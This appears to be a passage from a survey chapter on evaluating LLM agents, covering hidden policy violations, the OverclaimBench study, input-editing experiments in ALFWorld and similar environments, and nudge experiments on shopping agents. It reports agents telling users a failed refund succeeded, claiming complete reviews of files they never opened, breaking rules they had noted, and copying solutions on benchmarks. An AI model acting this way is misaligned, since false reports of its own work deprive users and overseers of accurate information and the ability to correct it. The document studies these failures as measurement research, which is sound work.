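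Later studies disagree widely about how common such successes are. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports that 27–78% of successes on τ-bench conceal violations. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports violations in only 1–5% of successes on the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, and in 12% on another benchmark, AgentDojo. The rates differ partly because Cao and colleagues also count violations in what the agent tells the customer, whereas the lower figures depend on a narrower set of encoded rules. Grading also affects the rate, because the τ-bench family compares the final database with the correct one. A forbidden refund therefore usually makes the whole run fail, which leaves few such violations among the successes. The rate may also depend on the model. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* cites another study in which 17 of 98 passing runs by a Gemma 4 model broke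 a rule.

Evaluators must also decide whether to count failed attempts at forbidden actions. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts only forbidden actions that took effect. If the refund agent requests a forbidden refund and the payment system rejects it, the log records the attempt but the score does not change. This scoring is reasonable for measuring damage, but a count of attempts better predicts what would happen under weaker controls.

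An agent may break few rules because it does very little. One of Levy and colleagues' agents had a small gap between its completion rate and its CuP because it rarely got far enough for the rules to apply. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents avoided every forbidden action in 91.2% of the runs with such restrictions, but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. Evaluations therefore need to report compliance alongside completion.

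Agents also break rules they have noticed. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 open models instructions and software that encouraged them to persist until a task was complete, and this increased violations. In most cases where agents broke a rule placed in the environment, they had first read it and written it down.

### OverclaimBench: checking reports against transcripts

Customers and managers usually read an agent's final message, not its transcript. If the refund tool returns an error and the agent tells the customer that her money is on its way, the run has failed but looks successful to her. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measures this as the share of failed runs whose final message claims success. Evaluators should check these claims against the state of the environment, because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges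 systematically fail to recognise false claims of success.

An agent can also misreport how it did the work. OverclaimBench, which Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, introduced, tests this with five reviewing jobs:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of cloud infrastructure (100 files)
- a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files)
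- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work (519 documents)

Each job contained one to four planted defects, such as a disabled fraud alarm. The agent was prompted to explain how it had scoped its review. All the material fitted within the proprietary models' context windows, so a lack of space could not explain why they left files unread.

The researchers tested eight proprietary models in their own command-line tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code, with 20 runs per model and job. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. A program then counted a file as touched if the results of the agent's tool calls included at least one line unique to that file. For runs with untouched files, a model judge compared the list of those files with the agent's final message and saved report.

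| What happened | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Agent left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those they misled the user by omission or by a false claim. The figure ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

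Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. They missed more because they had left material unread. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines, but only 2% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of these admissions came in reviews of proofs, where defects were hard to spot. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could have someone finish it.

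Smyth and colleagues also tested the effect of subagents, which are additional copies of a model that an agent can delegate work to. Six models did all five jobs under instructions either to use subagents or to work alone, with 600 runs in each condition. Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 87% to 97%, and the share of defects reported from 50% to 70%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

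The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The comparison of incomplete reviews doesn't support a conclusion about honesty, because delegation also changed which reviews were incomplete. There were 342 incomplete reviews without subagents and 195 with them, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. Across all 600 runs, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%. With delegation, a user would therefore receive fewer misleading reports, but an agent that left a review incomplete would be even less likely to disclose the gaps.

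The judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a misleading report was an omission or an explicit claim. This consistency is no substitute for human labels, because a judge can repeat the same mistake. The researchers designed the jobs mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and not to agents' work in general. However, in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found false or unsupported claims in 37% of reports from real coding sessions.

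### Deception or poor self-monitoring

OverclaimBench counts a report as false if the records contradict it. This definition deliberately requires no inference about intent, so the benchmark cannot establish whether an agent meant to deceive. An agent that skipped files might know this and hide it, or it might write the kind of report that usually follows a review without checking what it had read.

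Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost all of it. This is evidence against innocent miscounting, because agents that had merely lost track of a few files should make false claims mostly when they had read nearly everything. Some reports also used wording that was accurate but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", without mentioning that it had not opened 85 of them.

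Neither result shows intent, since an agent that writes its report from habit could produce both. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, but they did not test this. Delegation could also lead to a false report without intent. The harness can record which files the subagents opened, but the main agent may receive only their summaries and pass on a false assurance that it believes.

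A further experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Just before the final report, the harness could give half the agents an accurate list of the unopened files. If those agents disclosed the gaps, poor record-keeping would explain much of the problem. If they still claimed a complete review, missing information would not explain the false claim, although they might have ignored the list.

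### Choosing the measures in advance

With so many measures available, an evaluator can choose the one that makes an agent look good. The subagent experiment could be reported as an improvement or a decline, because false claims of a complete review fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs, while misleading reports rose from 81% to 94% of incomplete runs. Using many measures also makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. If an evaluator compares two equally good agents on twelve independent measures, the probability of finding at least one difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

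Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective and that developers could game the scores. They also let users change the weights or leave out a dimension that does not suit their purpose. This makes sense for a brainstorming tool, where variety is useful, but it also lets a vendor justify leaving out its worst result.

The best reply to the objection is to choose the measures before seeing any results. Smyth and colleagues did this for part of their study by recording every planted defect, and the exact lines needed to find it, before running any agents. The airline could likewise commit to pass^5, the average cost of errors, the share of successes in which the agent broke no rules, and the share of failed runs that the agent reports as successes. It should set the worst acceptable value for each and publish all four whatever the results.

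A company that fixes its measures in advance can still run several evaluations in private and publish only the best one. To prevent this, someone outside the company needs a record of every planned evaluation. If evaluators discover a problem only by reading transcripts, they should not ignore it. They can add a measure for it, say that they added it later, and test it on new runs. Evaluators can also change a measure to correct a mistake. Rabanser and colleagues revised their calculation of outcome consistency after readers found a mistake in an earlier version, and said so in the paper.

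## Editing an agent's inputs to see what it responds to

When the refund agent correctly refuses a request, it may have read in the booking record that the flight is on time, or it may refuse most requests regardless of the record. The airline's engineers can find out which with an intervention, in which they change the flight's status to "cancelled" and check whether the agent now grants the refund.

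Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the same idea to define what it means to act for an end. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

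0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. Now suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should go left. They also swap if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. A mouse that goes right in all three cases probably just has a habit of turning right.

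The mouse must know about the change, or its failure to adapt proves nothing. Kenton and colleagues also consider whether the system itself adapts or the process that created it does. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will keep switching it on. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most trained AI systems, whose policies no longer change once training ends. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but its prompt can describe a new tool or rule, so it may be able to adapt within a single run, and evaluators can test how far it does.

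### A script that solves ALFWorld

Before testing what an agent responds to, an evaluator should find out how much the task requires it to respond to anything. A scripted baseline, a simple program that follows a fixed routine, can establish this. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote one for ALFWorld, the simulated household, as part of an evaluation protocol called LOOKOUT. Their script, Patrol, works as follows:

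1. It uses the training games to count how often each kind of object lies in each kind of place, such as bowls in cabinets.
2. In a new game, it visits the most likely places first and opens any that are closed.
3. At each stop it checks one fact, whether the object it needs is there.
4. Once it finds the object, it runs a fixed sequence for that type of task, such as taking the bowl, cleaning it and putting it away.

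Patrol solves all 134 unseen games, in 9.7 steps on average. The expert program supplied with ALFWorld solves 90.3%, even though it can read hidden facts about the game's state, and the best trained language models also solve about 90%. A high ALFWorld score therefore does not show that an agent keeps track of what is happening around it, because the agent could have earned that score by recognising objects and searching in a good order.

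Agents can solve the games without reading the description of the room. At each step, the trained agents receive a list of permitted actions, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears on the list only if the bowl is there. A version of Patrol that reads the list and ignores the description also solves all 134 games.

The two versions of the script behave differently when the game changes. Chen and Chen added decoys to the list, so that taking the target object was an option at every stop. The version that reads the list then solved only 18.7% of games, while the version that reads the description still solved all of them. Next, they made 30% of actions such as taking or heating an object fail without any effect. The version that reads the description fell to 33.6%, because it never checks whether its actions worked. It solved every game again when given one extra rule: repeat any action that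 gets the reply "Nothing happens". Since a script can solve all the altered games, a language model's failures on them can't be explained by the games being impossible.

### Editing the description, the list or both

To test language models, Chen and Chen took 1,376 situations from games that the expert program had solved and edited each one so that the correct next action changed:

| Original situation | Edit | What the agent should now do |
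|---|---|---|
| The target object is not here | Add it | Take it |
| The target object is here | Remove it | Stop trying to take it |
| The last action succeeded | Change the reply to "Nothing happens" | Repeat the action |
| The agent is at a closed container | Show it as open and empty | Stop trying to open it |

They made each edit in the description alone, in the list alone, or in both, and measured the agent's responsiveness:

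R = σ [π(A | xᵉ) − π(A | x)]

Here x is the original input, xᵉ is the edited input, and π(A | x) is the probability that the agent takes action A when it receives x. σ is 1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if it should make A less likely. An agent that follows the edit perfectly has a responsiveness of 1, and one that ignores it has a responsiveness of 0.

Chen and Chen estimated the probabilities by sampling eight responses to each input. Suppose an agent takes the bowl in 7 of 8 samples when the bowl is there, and tries to take it in 3 of 8 after the edit removes it. Since the edit should make this action less likely, R = −1 × (3/8 − 7/8) = 0.5.

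They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, along with four versions that other researchers had trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The strongest was GiGPO-7B, named after its training method. Its average responsiveness was 0.50 to edits of the description, 0.25 to edits of the list, and 0.69 to edits of both. A smaller model trained with the same method responded more to edits of the list (0.44) than of the description (0.24), a difference between the two models that success rate alone would not show.

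An agent might also react to any change in its input, relevant or not. To control for this, Chen and Chen added unrelated objects or reordered the list. These edits changed GiGPO-7B's actions about as much as resampling on an identical input did, so its responses to the other edits were not just reactions to any change.

GiGPO-7B barely responded when both the description and the list indicated that its last action had failed, with a responsiveness of 0.03. Four of the other five models also scored below 0.1.

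### Complete games with altered inputs

An agent that misses one cue may still recover later, so Chen and Chen also ran complete games under altered conditions. These are the success rates for three of the trained models on the 134 unseen games:

| Condition | GiGPO-7B | GiGPO-1.5B | GRPO-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.8% | 79.1% | 60.5% |
| Every description blank | 74.6% | 52.2% | 18.7% |
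| Decoys in the action list | 83.6% | 61.2% | 49.3% |
| Blank descriptions and decoys | 23.9% | 25.4% | 6.7% |
| 30% of object-handling actions silently fail | 87.3% | 67.2% | 52.2% |
| True hint about the object's location | 99.3% | 91.8% | 77.6% |
| False hint | 64.9% | 61.9% | 38.8% |

GiGPO-7B scored 74.6% with blank descriptions, but it still had the list, which contains the same information. Blanking the descriptions lowered its score by 17 percentage points and adding decoys to the list lowered it by 8, but doing both lowered it by 68. That left it only slightly above the list-reading script's score with decoys. When two inputs carry the same information, removing one at a time greatly understates how much the agent depends on that information.

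When Chen and Chen removed the list altogether, every agent failed every game, because the list also supplies the exact wording of commands. For example, GiGPO-7B typed "go to coffee table 1" where the game expected "coffeetable 1". This edit tested whether the agents could guess the spelling, so Chen and Chen did not use it to measure perception.

Silent failures did little damage. GiGPO-7B repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, but it usually responded to the failure later, when the next action it needed was not on the list. This added 7.4 steps to the average game. Its success rate fell by 4.5 percentage points, or six games, which could be chance because each agent played each game only once.

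After a false hint, GiGPO-7B went to the named place first in every game, which is reasonable if the user is usually right. The more serious problem is that it often failed to recover, even though it had 50 steps and Patrol needs about ten. Similarly, if a customer falsely claims that her flight was cancelled, it is sensible for the refund agent to look up the flight, but it should then act on what it finds.

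### Renaming the actions

Many developers train agents to imitate recorded runs by a stronger model. An agent could learn from these runs what each action does, or it could learn only which words to type. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities by renaming actions in 16 environments without changing their effects. One version used synonyms, such as "navigate to" for "go to", and the other used meaningless symbols. Both kept a written explanation of what each action does.

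Renaming could also make the tasks harder for all models, so Gu and colleagues tested models with and without this training. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The scores on the renamed tasks are averages over the two versions.

| Environment | Original names: untrained | Original names: trained | Renamed: untrained | Renamed: trained |
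|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 37.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 60.1 | 86.2 | 53.0 | 63.3 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 86.4 | 13.9 | 82.6 |

On ALFWorld, training raised the score by 5 points with the original names but lowered it by 12.5 points with new ones. On ScienceWorld, 10 of the 26 points gained remained after the renaming, and on WebShop nearly all of the gain remained. An evaluator could not distinguish these cases from the original scores alone.

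Trained agents often kept using the old names even after the environment had repeatedly rejected them, which untrained agents almost never did. But renaming can also hurt models that had no such training. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.25 in another version of WebShop when the names were replaced with symbols. A drop in a trained agent's score is therefore hard to interpret without an untrained model for comparison.

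Gu and colleagues also gave agents both names for every action at once and counted which ones they used. For each task, they calculated

(uses of the old name + 1) / (uses of the new name + 1)

and then took the geometric mean over all tasks. A result of 1 means no preference. In ALFWorld, two untrained models scored 0.96 and 1.23, while AgentLM-13B, a model trained on recorded runs, scored 15.5. But preference is not the same as dependence. The larger AgentLM-70B scored 0.93 in WebShop, which suggests that it was happy with either name, yet its success score there fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when it had only the synonyms.

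### Removing or replacing the instructions

An agent can also keep acting without knowing its task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) took 400 situations from the middle of runs in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions and the environment's current state, and the prompt allowed it to ask the user a question instead of acting. Five models gave ten responses to each situation.

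GPT-5.6-Sol, the most capable of the five, acted without asking in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it did so 99.7% of the time when its previous steps suggested an obvious next action, and 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

These figures are less alarming than they first appear, because an agent that has just carried a phone to a closed safe can reasonably guess what to do next, and opening the safe does no harm. Guessing is harder to justify when the agent is buying something. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in WebShop, and in 920 of them it wrote that it did not know what the user wanted. A model judge rated all 920 as choices that depended on the missing information.

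Liu and colleagues also ran complete tasks with damaged instructions. In ScienceWorld, for example, they removed the rule for which box an object belonged in. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 84.0% of runs with full instructions. With damaged instructions, it succeeded in 52.0% when it could ask for clarification and 35.3% when it could not. There were 62 runs that it passed with full instructions but failed with damaged ones even though it could ask. It asked no questions in 59 of them. The ALFWorld version of this test is less informative, since a damaged instruction like "kettle shelf" still conveys that the kettle belongs on the shelf.

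A stronger test by Liu and colleagues replaces the whole instruction with a different one. Suppose the agent in a recorded run selects a blue product, and the instruction is then changed to ask for red while the page stays the same. An agent that still selects blue is following the pattern of the run rather than the instruction. They built 458 such cases and tested seven small open models at several points while training them on recorded runs. The share of responses that repeated the recorded action, although it no longer fit the instruction, rose during training in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, it rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B.

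Training Qwen3-8B on examples that restate the task before each action was also not enough. In one case, the model correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. An evaluator who reads only the agent's reasoning could conclude that it was following the instruction.

### Planting the answer in the environment

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents respond to useful information they do not expect, whereas changing an input tests whether they respond to information they do expect. The researchers placed a complete solution in the environment and counted how often agents saw it and how often they opened, ran or otherwise used it. In two coding benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage email, calendars and other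 everyday apps, it was a command documented as returning the complete solution.

These are the results for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with ten attempts per task:

| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% |

Suspicion of a trap does not seem to explain why agents left the solution unused. A model judge read the reasoning that followed each sighting in these runs and found no cases of suspicion. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent's reasoning did not mention the solution in 96.8% of them. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b was also able to use the information. When the researchers told it to find the file and run it, it did so in 95% of attempts, and its success rate rose to 81.7%, from 55.9% when the file was there but the prompt did not mention it.

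Several choices in the test affected how often agents used the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11.1% of attempts with low reasoning effort and 37.1% with high. Giving agents a dedicated tool for editing files raised their scores on SWE-bench Verified but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Putting an instruction to read the file first in its name made no real difference.

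Engländer and colleagues describe this as a lack of curiosity. However, many of the evaluations described earlier would count copying a planted answer as cheating, so a low rate of use is not always bad. The judge found little sign that the agents were being scrupulous, since few said they preferred to solve the task themselves. The result also seems to conflict with the high rates of cheating on Cybench, but agents there went looking for published solutions, while the planted solutions appeared when agents were looking for something else.

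### Testing for a goal in a grid world

Pursuing a goal also involves ignoring irrelevant objects. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a grid world, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to reach a target square one move at a time. The researchers gave the model the whole map, so they could compute the best moves from any position and compare them with the model's choices. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, with varying numbers of walls.

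The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger and more crowded grids. Arghal and colleagues then reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the target. None of these changes makes the task harder, and they found no statistically significant change in performance. This is some evidence that the model was moving toward the target rather than following a habit such as moving right.

The model fetched the key and reached the target in every run when a locked door blocked the way. After the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still collected the useless key in 17% of runs. It made few bad moves, but 75% of them went towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress, as in many games.

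A model that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing the goal, but with a mistaken idea of the map. Arghal and colleagues trained a small classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches could be coincidence. If the target is up and to the right on an open grid, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so even a random move has a good chance of being optimal on an inaccurate map. The classifier also identified only about 70–75% of squares correctly. Mistaken beliefs are still a plausible explanation for many errors, but a test of behaviour alone cannot distinguish them from a weak goal.

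### Unfamiliar inputs or ignored inputs

The main objection to all these tests is that an edited environment may be unfamiliar to the agent. Ordinary ALFWorld games contain no decoys and no random failures, so GiGPO-7B had no reason to learn to repeat a failed action. Chen and Chen acknowledge that their agents may have failed for lack of exposure to such events, even if they can perceive them.

Some edits are less open to this objection. When Liu and colleagues replace a request for blue with a request for red, every part of the input is ordinary, and only the combination is new. Renaming actions is stranger, but untrained models coped with it in most environments, so it generally did not make the tasks much harder. The objection applies most strongly to decoys and silent failures. Patrol proves that games with these changes can be solved, but a programmer wrote its rules for handling them.

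Chen and Chen say their next step is to train a control agent on altered games, which would help to settle the question. A researcher could train one copy of a model on ordinary games and another, for just as long, on a mixture that includes decoys and silent failures. Both would then play new games with the same kinds of changes. If the second copy succeeded, lack of exposure would explain much of the first copy's failure. If it still failed after plenty of practice, it would be more likely that the model cannot use the input.

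The second copy might succeed by learning a narrow trick, like Patrol's rule of repeating any action that gets the reply "Nothing happens", without paying more attention to anything else. The researcher should therefore leave at least one kind of change out of the training and test the copy on it separately.

Liu and colleagues added a penalty to the way models train on recorded runs. For each recorded response, they measured how poorly the model predicted it when given the correct task (L) and when given a similar but different task (L′). A model that uses the task should predict the response less well when given the wrong one, so L′/L should be high. The penalty applied if this ratio fell below its starting value. Qwen3-8B's average success on new types of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%, and the model repeated fewer unsuitable actions when the instruction changed. This suggests that training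 can make a model respond more to its inputs, but the researchers trained it on swapped tasks, not on failed actions or false lists.

Engländer and colleagues had less success with three ways of training agents to use unexpected information, one of which removed files in the middle of a run and later restored them. None made agents more likely to use a planted solution. Exposing agents to surprises is evidently not always enough to teach them to use unexpected information, although another training method might work.

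If an airline only wants to know whether its agent can handle a failed refund call, it hardly matters why the agent mishandles one, because customers will lose their money either way. But the engineers who have to fix the agent need to know why. They could train it on more failed calls if it has seen too few, but if it cannot use error messages at all, they would do better to have the scaffold check every refund.

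### Similar tests on larger and newer models

LOOKOUT's models are far smaller than those behind current commercial agents, so its results may not apply to those agents. Other researchers have tested larger models on some of the same questions.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared runs with a single added fault to runs with none, using six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, on 24 tool-use tasks. When a tool returned an explicit error, agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%, they did so in 58.8% of runs. Agents also treated something as a problem in 26.8% of runs without an added fault, partly because the environments produce errors of their own. Asking the agent to check each result did not improve detection.

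These models seem much more alert to error messages than GiGPO-7B, but the two measures differ. Kraishan counted any sign that the agent saw a problem, while Chen and Chen counted only whether it repeated the action. Agents also can't fairly be expected to notice every wrong value. If the booking tool returns a price of $300 instead of $240, the refund agent cannot detect the mistake without a second source. Agents can still do harm by trusting such values. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6–26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication, which happened when agents accepted faulty data the first time they saw it.

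Frontier models can depend heavily on observations when they have no other source for the same information. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tests agents at xiangqi, or Chinese chess. When the agents no longer received an updated board or had commands to query it, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success fell from 51.7% to 20.0% and GPT-5.5's from 50.8% to 9.5%. These drops probably overstate the effect of losing that information, because the restricted version also used a different prompt and the researchers had chosen positions that agents had won with a full view. In a follow-up with matched prompts, removing only the query commands lowered success by 15.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14.3 points for GPT-5.5.

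Other tasks require much less looking. In *A Decade in a Day* (2026), agents operated software through commands. Telling them not to inspect the state of their work lowered their success rate on 368 tasks only from 72.3% to 60.3%. The 12-point drop could mean that the agents make little use of what they see, or that most of the tasks can be done without looking. A scripted baseline like Patrol would help distinguish these explanations.

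The test closest to Kenton and colleagues' definition changes the effect of an action. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses a game in which agents can read records and then travel back in time once to change events. Whatever an agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can lock the fact it needs to change. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 read such a record in a quarter to three-quarters of games. All three played optimally when reading locked nothing, so the basic game was not too hard for them.

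A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and the same reminder on every record prevented most of them. The models could therefore work out the new effect of reading, but often didn't unless they were reminded at the right moment. If the airline makes refunds irreversible, Zhang's result suggests repeating the warning whenever the agent is about to issue a refund, rather than relying on a line in the policy at the start.

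## Randomised experiments on agents' choices

Suppose the airline cancels a flight and asks its agent to rebook each passenger on a suitable alternative. Several flights would do, so the agent completes the task whichever one it picks, and we can't tell from a 100% success rate how it chose. It might have compared prices and arrival times or taken the first flight on the list.

The edits in the previous section test whether an agent notices a change that makes a different action correct. When no single action is correct, an evaluator can vary the options over many trials and measure how each feature shifts the agent's choices. The evaluator has to assign the features randomly, because the flight at the top of a real list may also be the cheapest, which would make it unclear whether the agent chose it for its position or its price. Most of these experiments use online shopping.

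### ABxLab: altering a shop's pages

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced ABxLab, software that fetches each web page for an agent, changes the text according to the experimenter's rules, and passes the altered page to the agent. The experiments used the online shop from WebArena. In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to add the better product to the cart. The trial ended when the agent added a product or after ten actions.

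The alterations were nudges, small changes in presentation that can steer a choice without removing any option. Cherep and colleagues wrote ten, two for each of five types:

- authority, such as a line calling the product the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site
- social proof, such as "This product is a best seller!"
- scarcity, such as a claim that the product is available only for the next hour
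- negative framing, such as a warning that the product cannot be returned
- incentives, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free"

The experiment used a factorial design, which crosses every factor with every other. It combined each of 10 nudges with each of 50 product pairs under three conditions: no nudge, a nudge on one product, and a nudge on the other. This gave 10 × 50 × 3 = 1,500 trials per model. Every product appeared both with and without each nudge, so the nudged products were on average no better or cheaper than their rivals.

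Seventeen models completed these trials with three sets of product pairs. In the original set, the two products' ratings differed by up to 10 percentage points and their prices by up to 50%. The second set contained new pairs with identical ratings, and for the third, ABxLab also made the displayed prices of those pairs equal. Including some smaller experiments, there were more than 80,000 trials. For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each, covering all 1,500 trials in the original set.

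### From choices to percentage points

These invented counts for one agent show how to calculate an effect:

| Condition | Chose the product viewed first | Chose the product viewed second |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 120 | 80 |
| Nudge on the product viewed first | 150 | 50 |
| Nudge on the product viewed second | 90 | 110 |

In the 400 trials with a nudge, the agent chose the nudged product 260 times (65%) and its rival 140 times (35%), so the effect of the nudge is 30 percentage points. Across all 600 trials, it chose the product it viewed first 360 times (60%), so the effect of order is 20 points. A factorial design saves trials mainly by using the same ones to measure both effects.

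A linear probability model estimates all the effects together. Leaving out some terms that let effects differ between models and combine with one another, the one in ABxLab is

Y = α + β₁ (nudged) + β₂ (viewed first) + β₃ (higher rated) + β₄ (cheaper) + ε.

Each trial gives two rows of data, one per product. Y is 1 if the agent chose the product and 0 if not, each term in brackets is 1 or 0, and ε is random noise. Each trial has its own baseline, α, so the model compares the two products within a trial. In the example, β₁ = 0.30 and β₂ = 0.20, so a nudged product that the agent also viewed first should lead the other product by 50 percentage points, or 75% to 25%. This matches the agent's choices in the example.

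A nudge effect of 30 points means that the nudged product leads its rival by 30 points, 65% to 35%. Without a nudge, a product is chosen in half its trials on average, so the nudge has raised its share by only 15 points. Some effects in ABxLab exceed 50 points, which is possible because a lead can be as large as 100 points.

The uncertainty of an estimate depends on the number of independent observations. Trials that share a sentence are not fully independent, because if an agent responds unusually strongly to the name Wirecutter, this affects all 100 trials with the sentence that mentions it. When m trials share a sentence and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent trials. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05 the factor is about 6, so 1,000 nudged trials carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. Clustered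 standard errors widen the confidence intervals to allow for this. Cherep and colleagues clustered their results by sentence and by product category, but with only ten sentences the intervals may still be too narrow.

### Agents compared with people

These are the effects, in percentage points, for six of the 17 models and for the human participants. A negative order effect means the agent favoured the product it viewed second. The last column is from the trials with equal ratings and prices, which had no human participants.

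| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o4-mini | 11.1 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 38.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
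| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – |

Ratings had the largest effect on most agents, between 34 and 81 points for 14 of the 17 models. Price mattered much more when ratings were equal. For o3, the effect of a lower price rose from 15 to 83 points. When ABxLab then displayed equal prices for the same pairs, agents no longer preferred the product that had been cheaper, so they must have been responding to the displayed price and not to some other feature of cheap products. ABxLab had no such check for ratings, which came from the shop's catalogue, and a product with a higher rating may also have a better description.

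GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it viewed first, which made it appear immune to nudges. An agent that always chooses the first product it views will choose the nudged one in half the trials, even if a nudge could easily sway it in another layout.

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible to all these influences than people are. Only the nudge had a statistically significant effect on the human participants. But the human results are averages over 30 people with different tastes. If half of them always bought the cheaper product and half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though everyone chose by price. Running one model 1,500 times is more like asking one shopper 1,500 times. The comparison therefore shows that agents are more uniform than a group of people, but not that each person is less sensitive than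 an agent. Estimating the effects separately for each participant would help, although 50 choices per person would give only rough estimates.

Uniformity matters in itself because, if thousands of customers send the same agent to shop for them, one sentence on a page could redirect most of their purchases. Few studies in this field include a human comparison group. One exception, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), adapts a decision task designed for people and uses human behaviour as the baseline.

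### When sensitivity is a mistake

Sensitivity to a feature is not necessarily an error. A shopper who knows little else about two products can reasonably prefer the one with the higher rating, but not whichever came first when the order is random.

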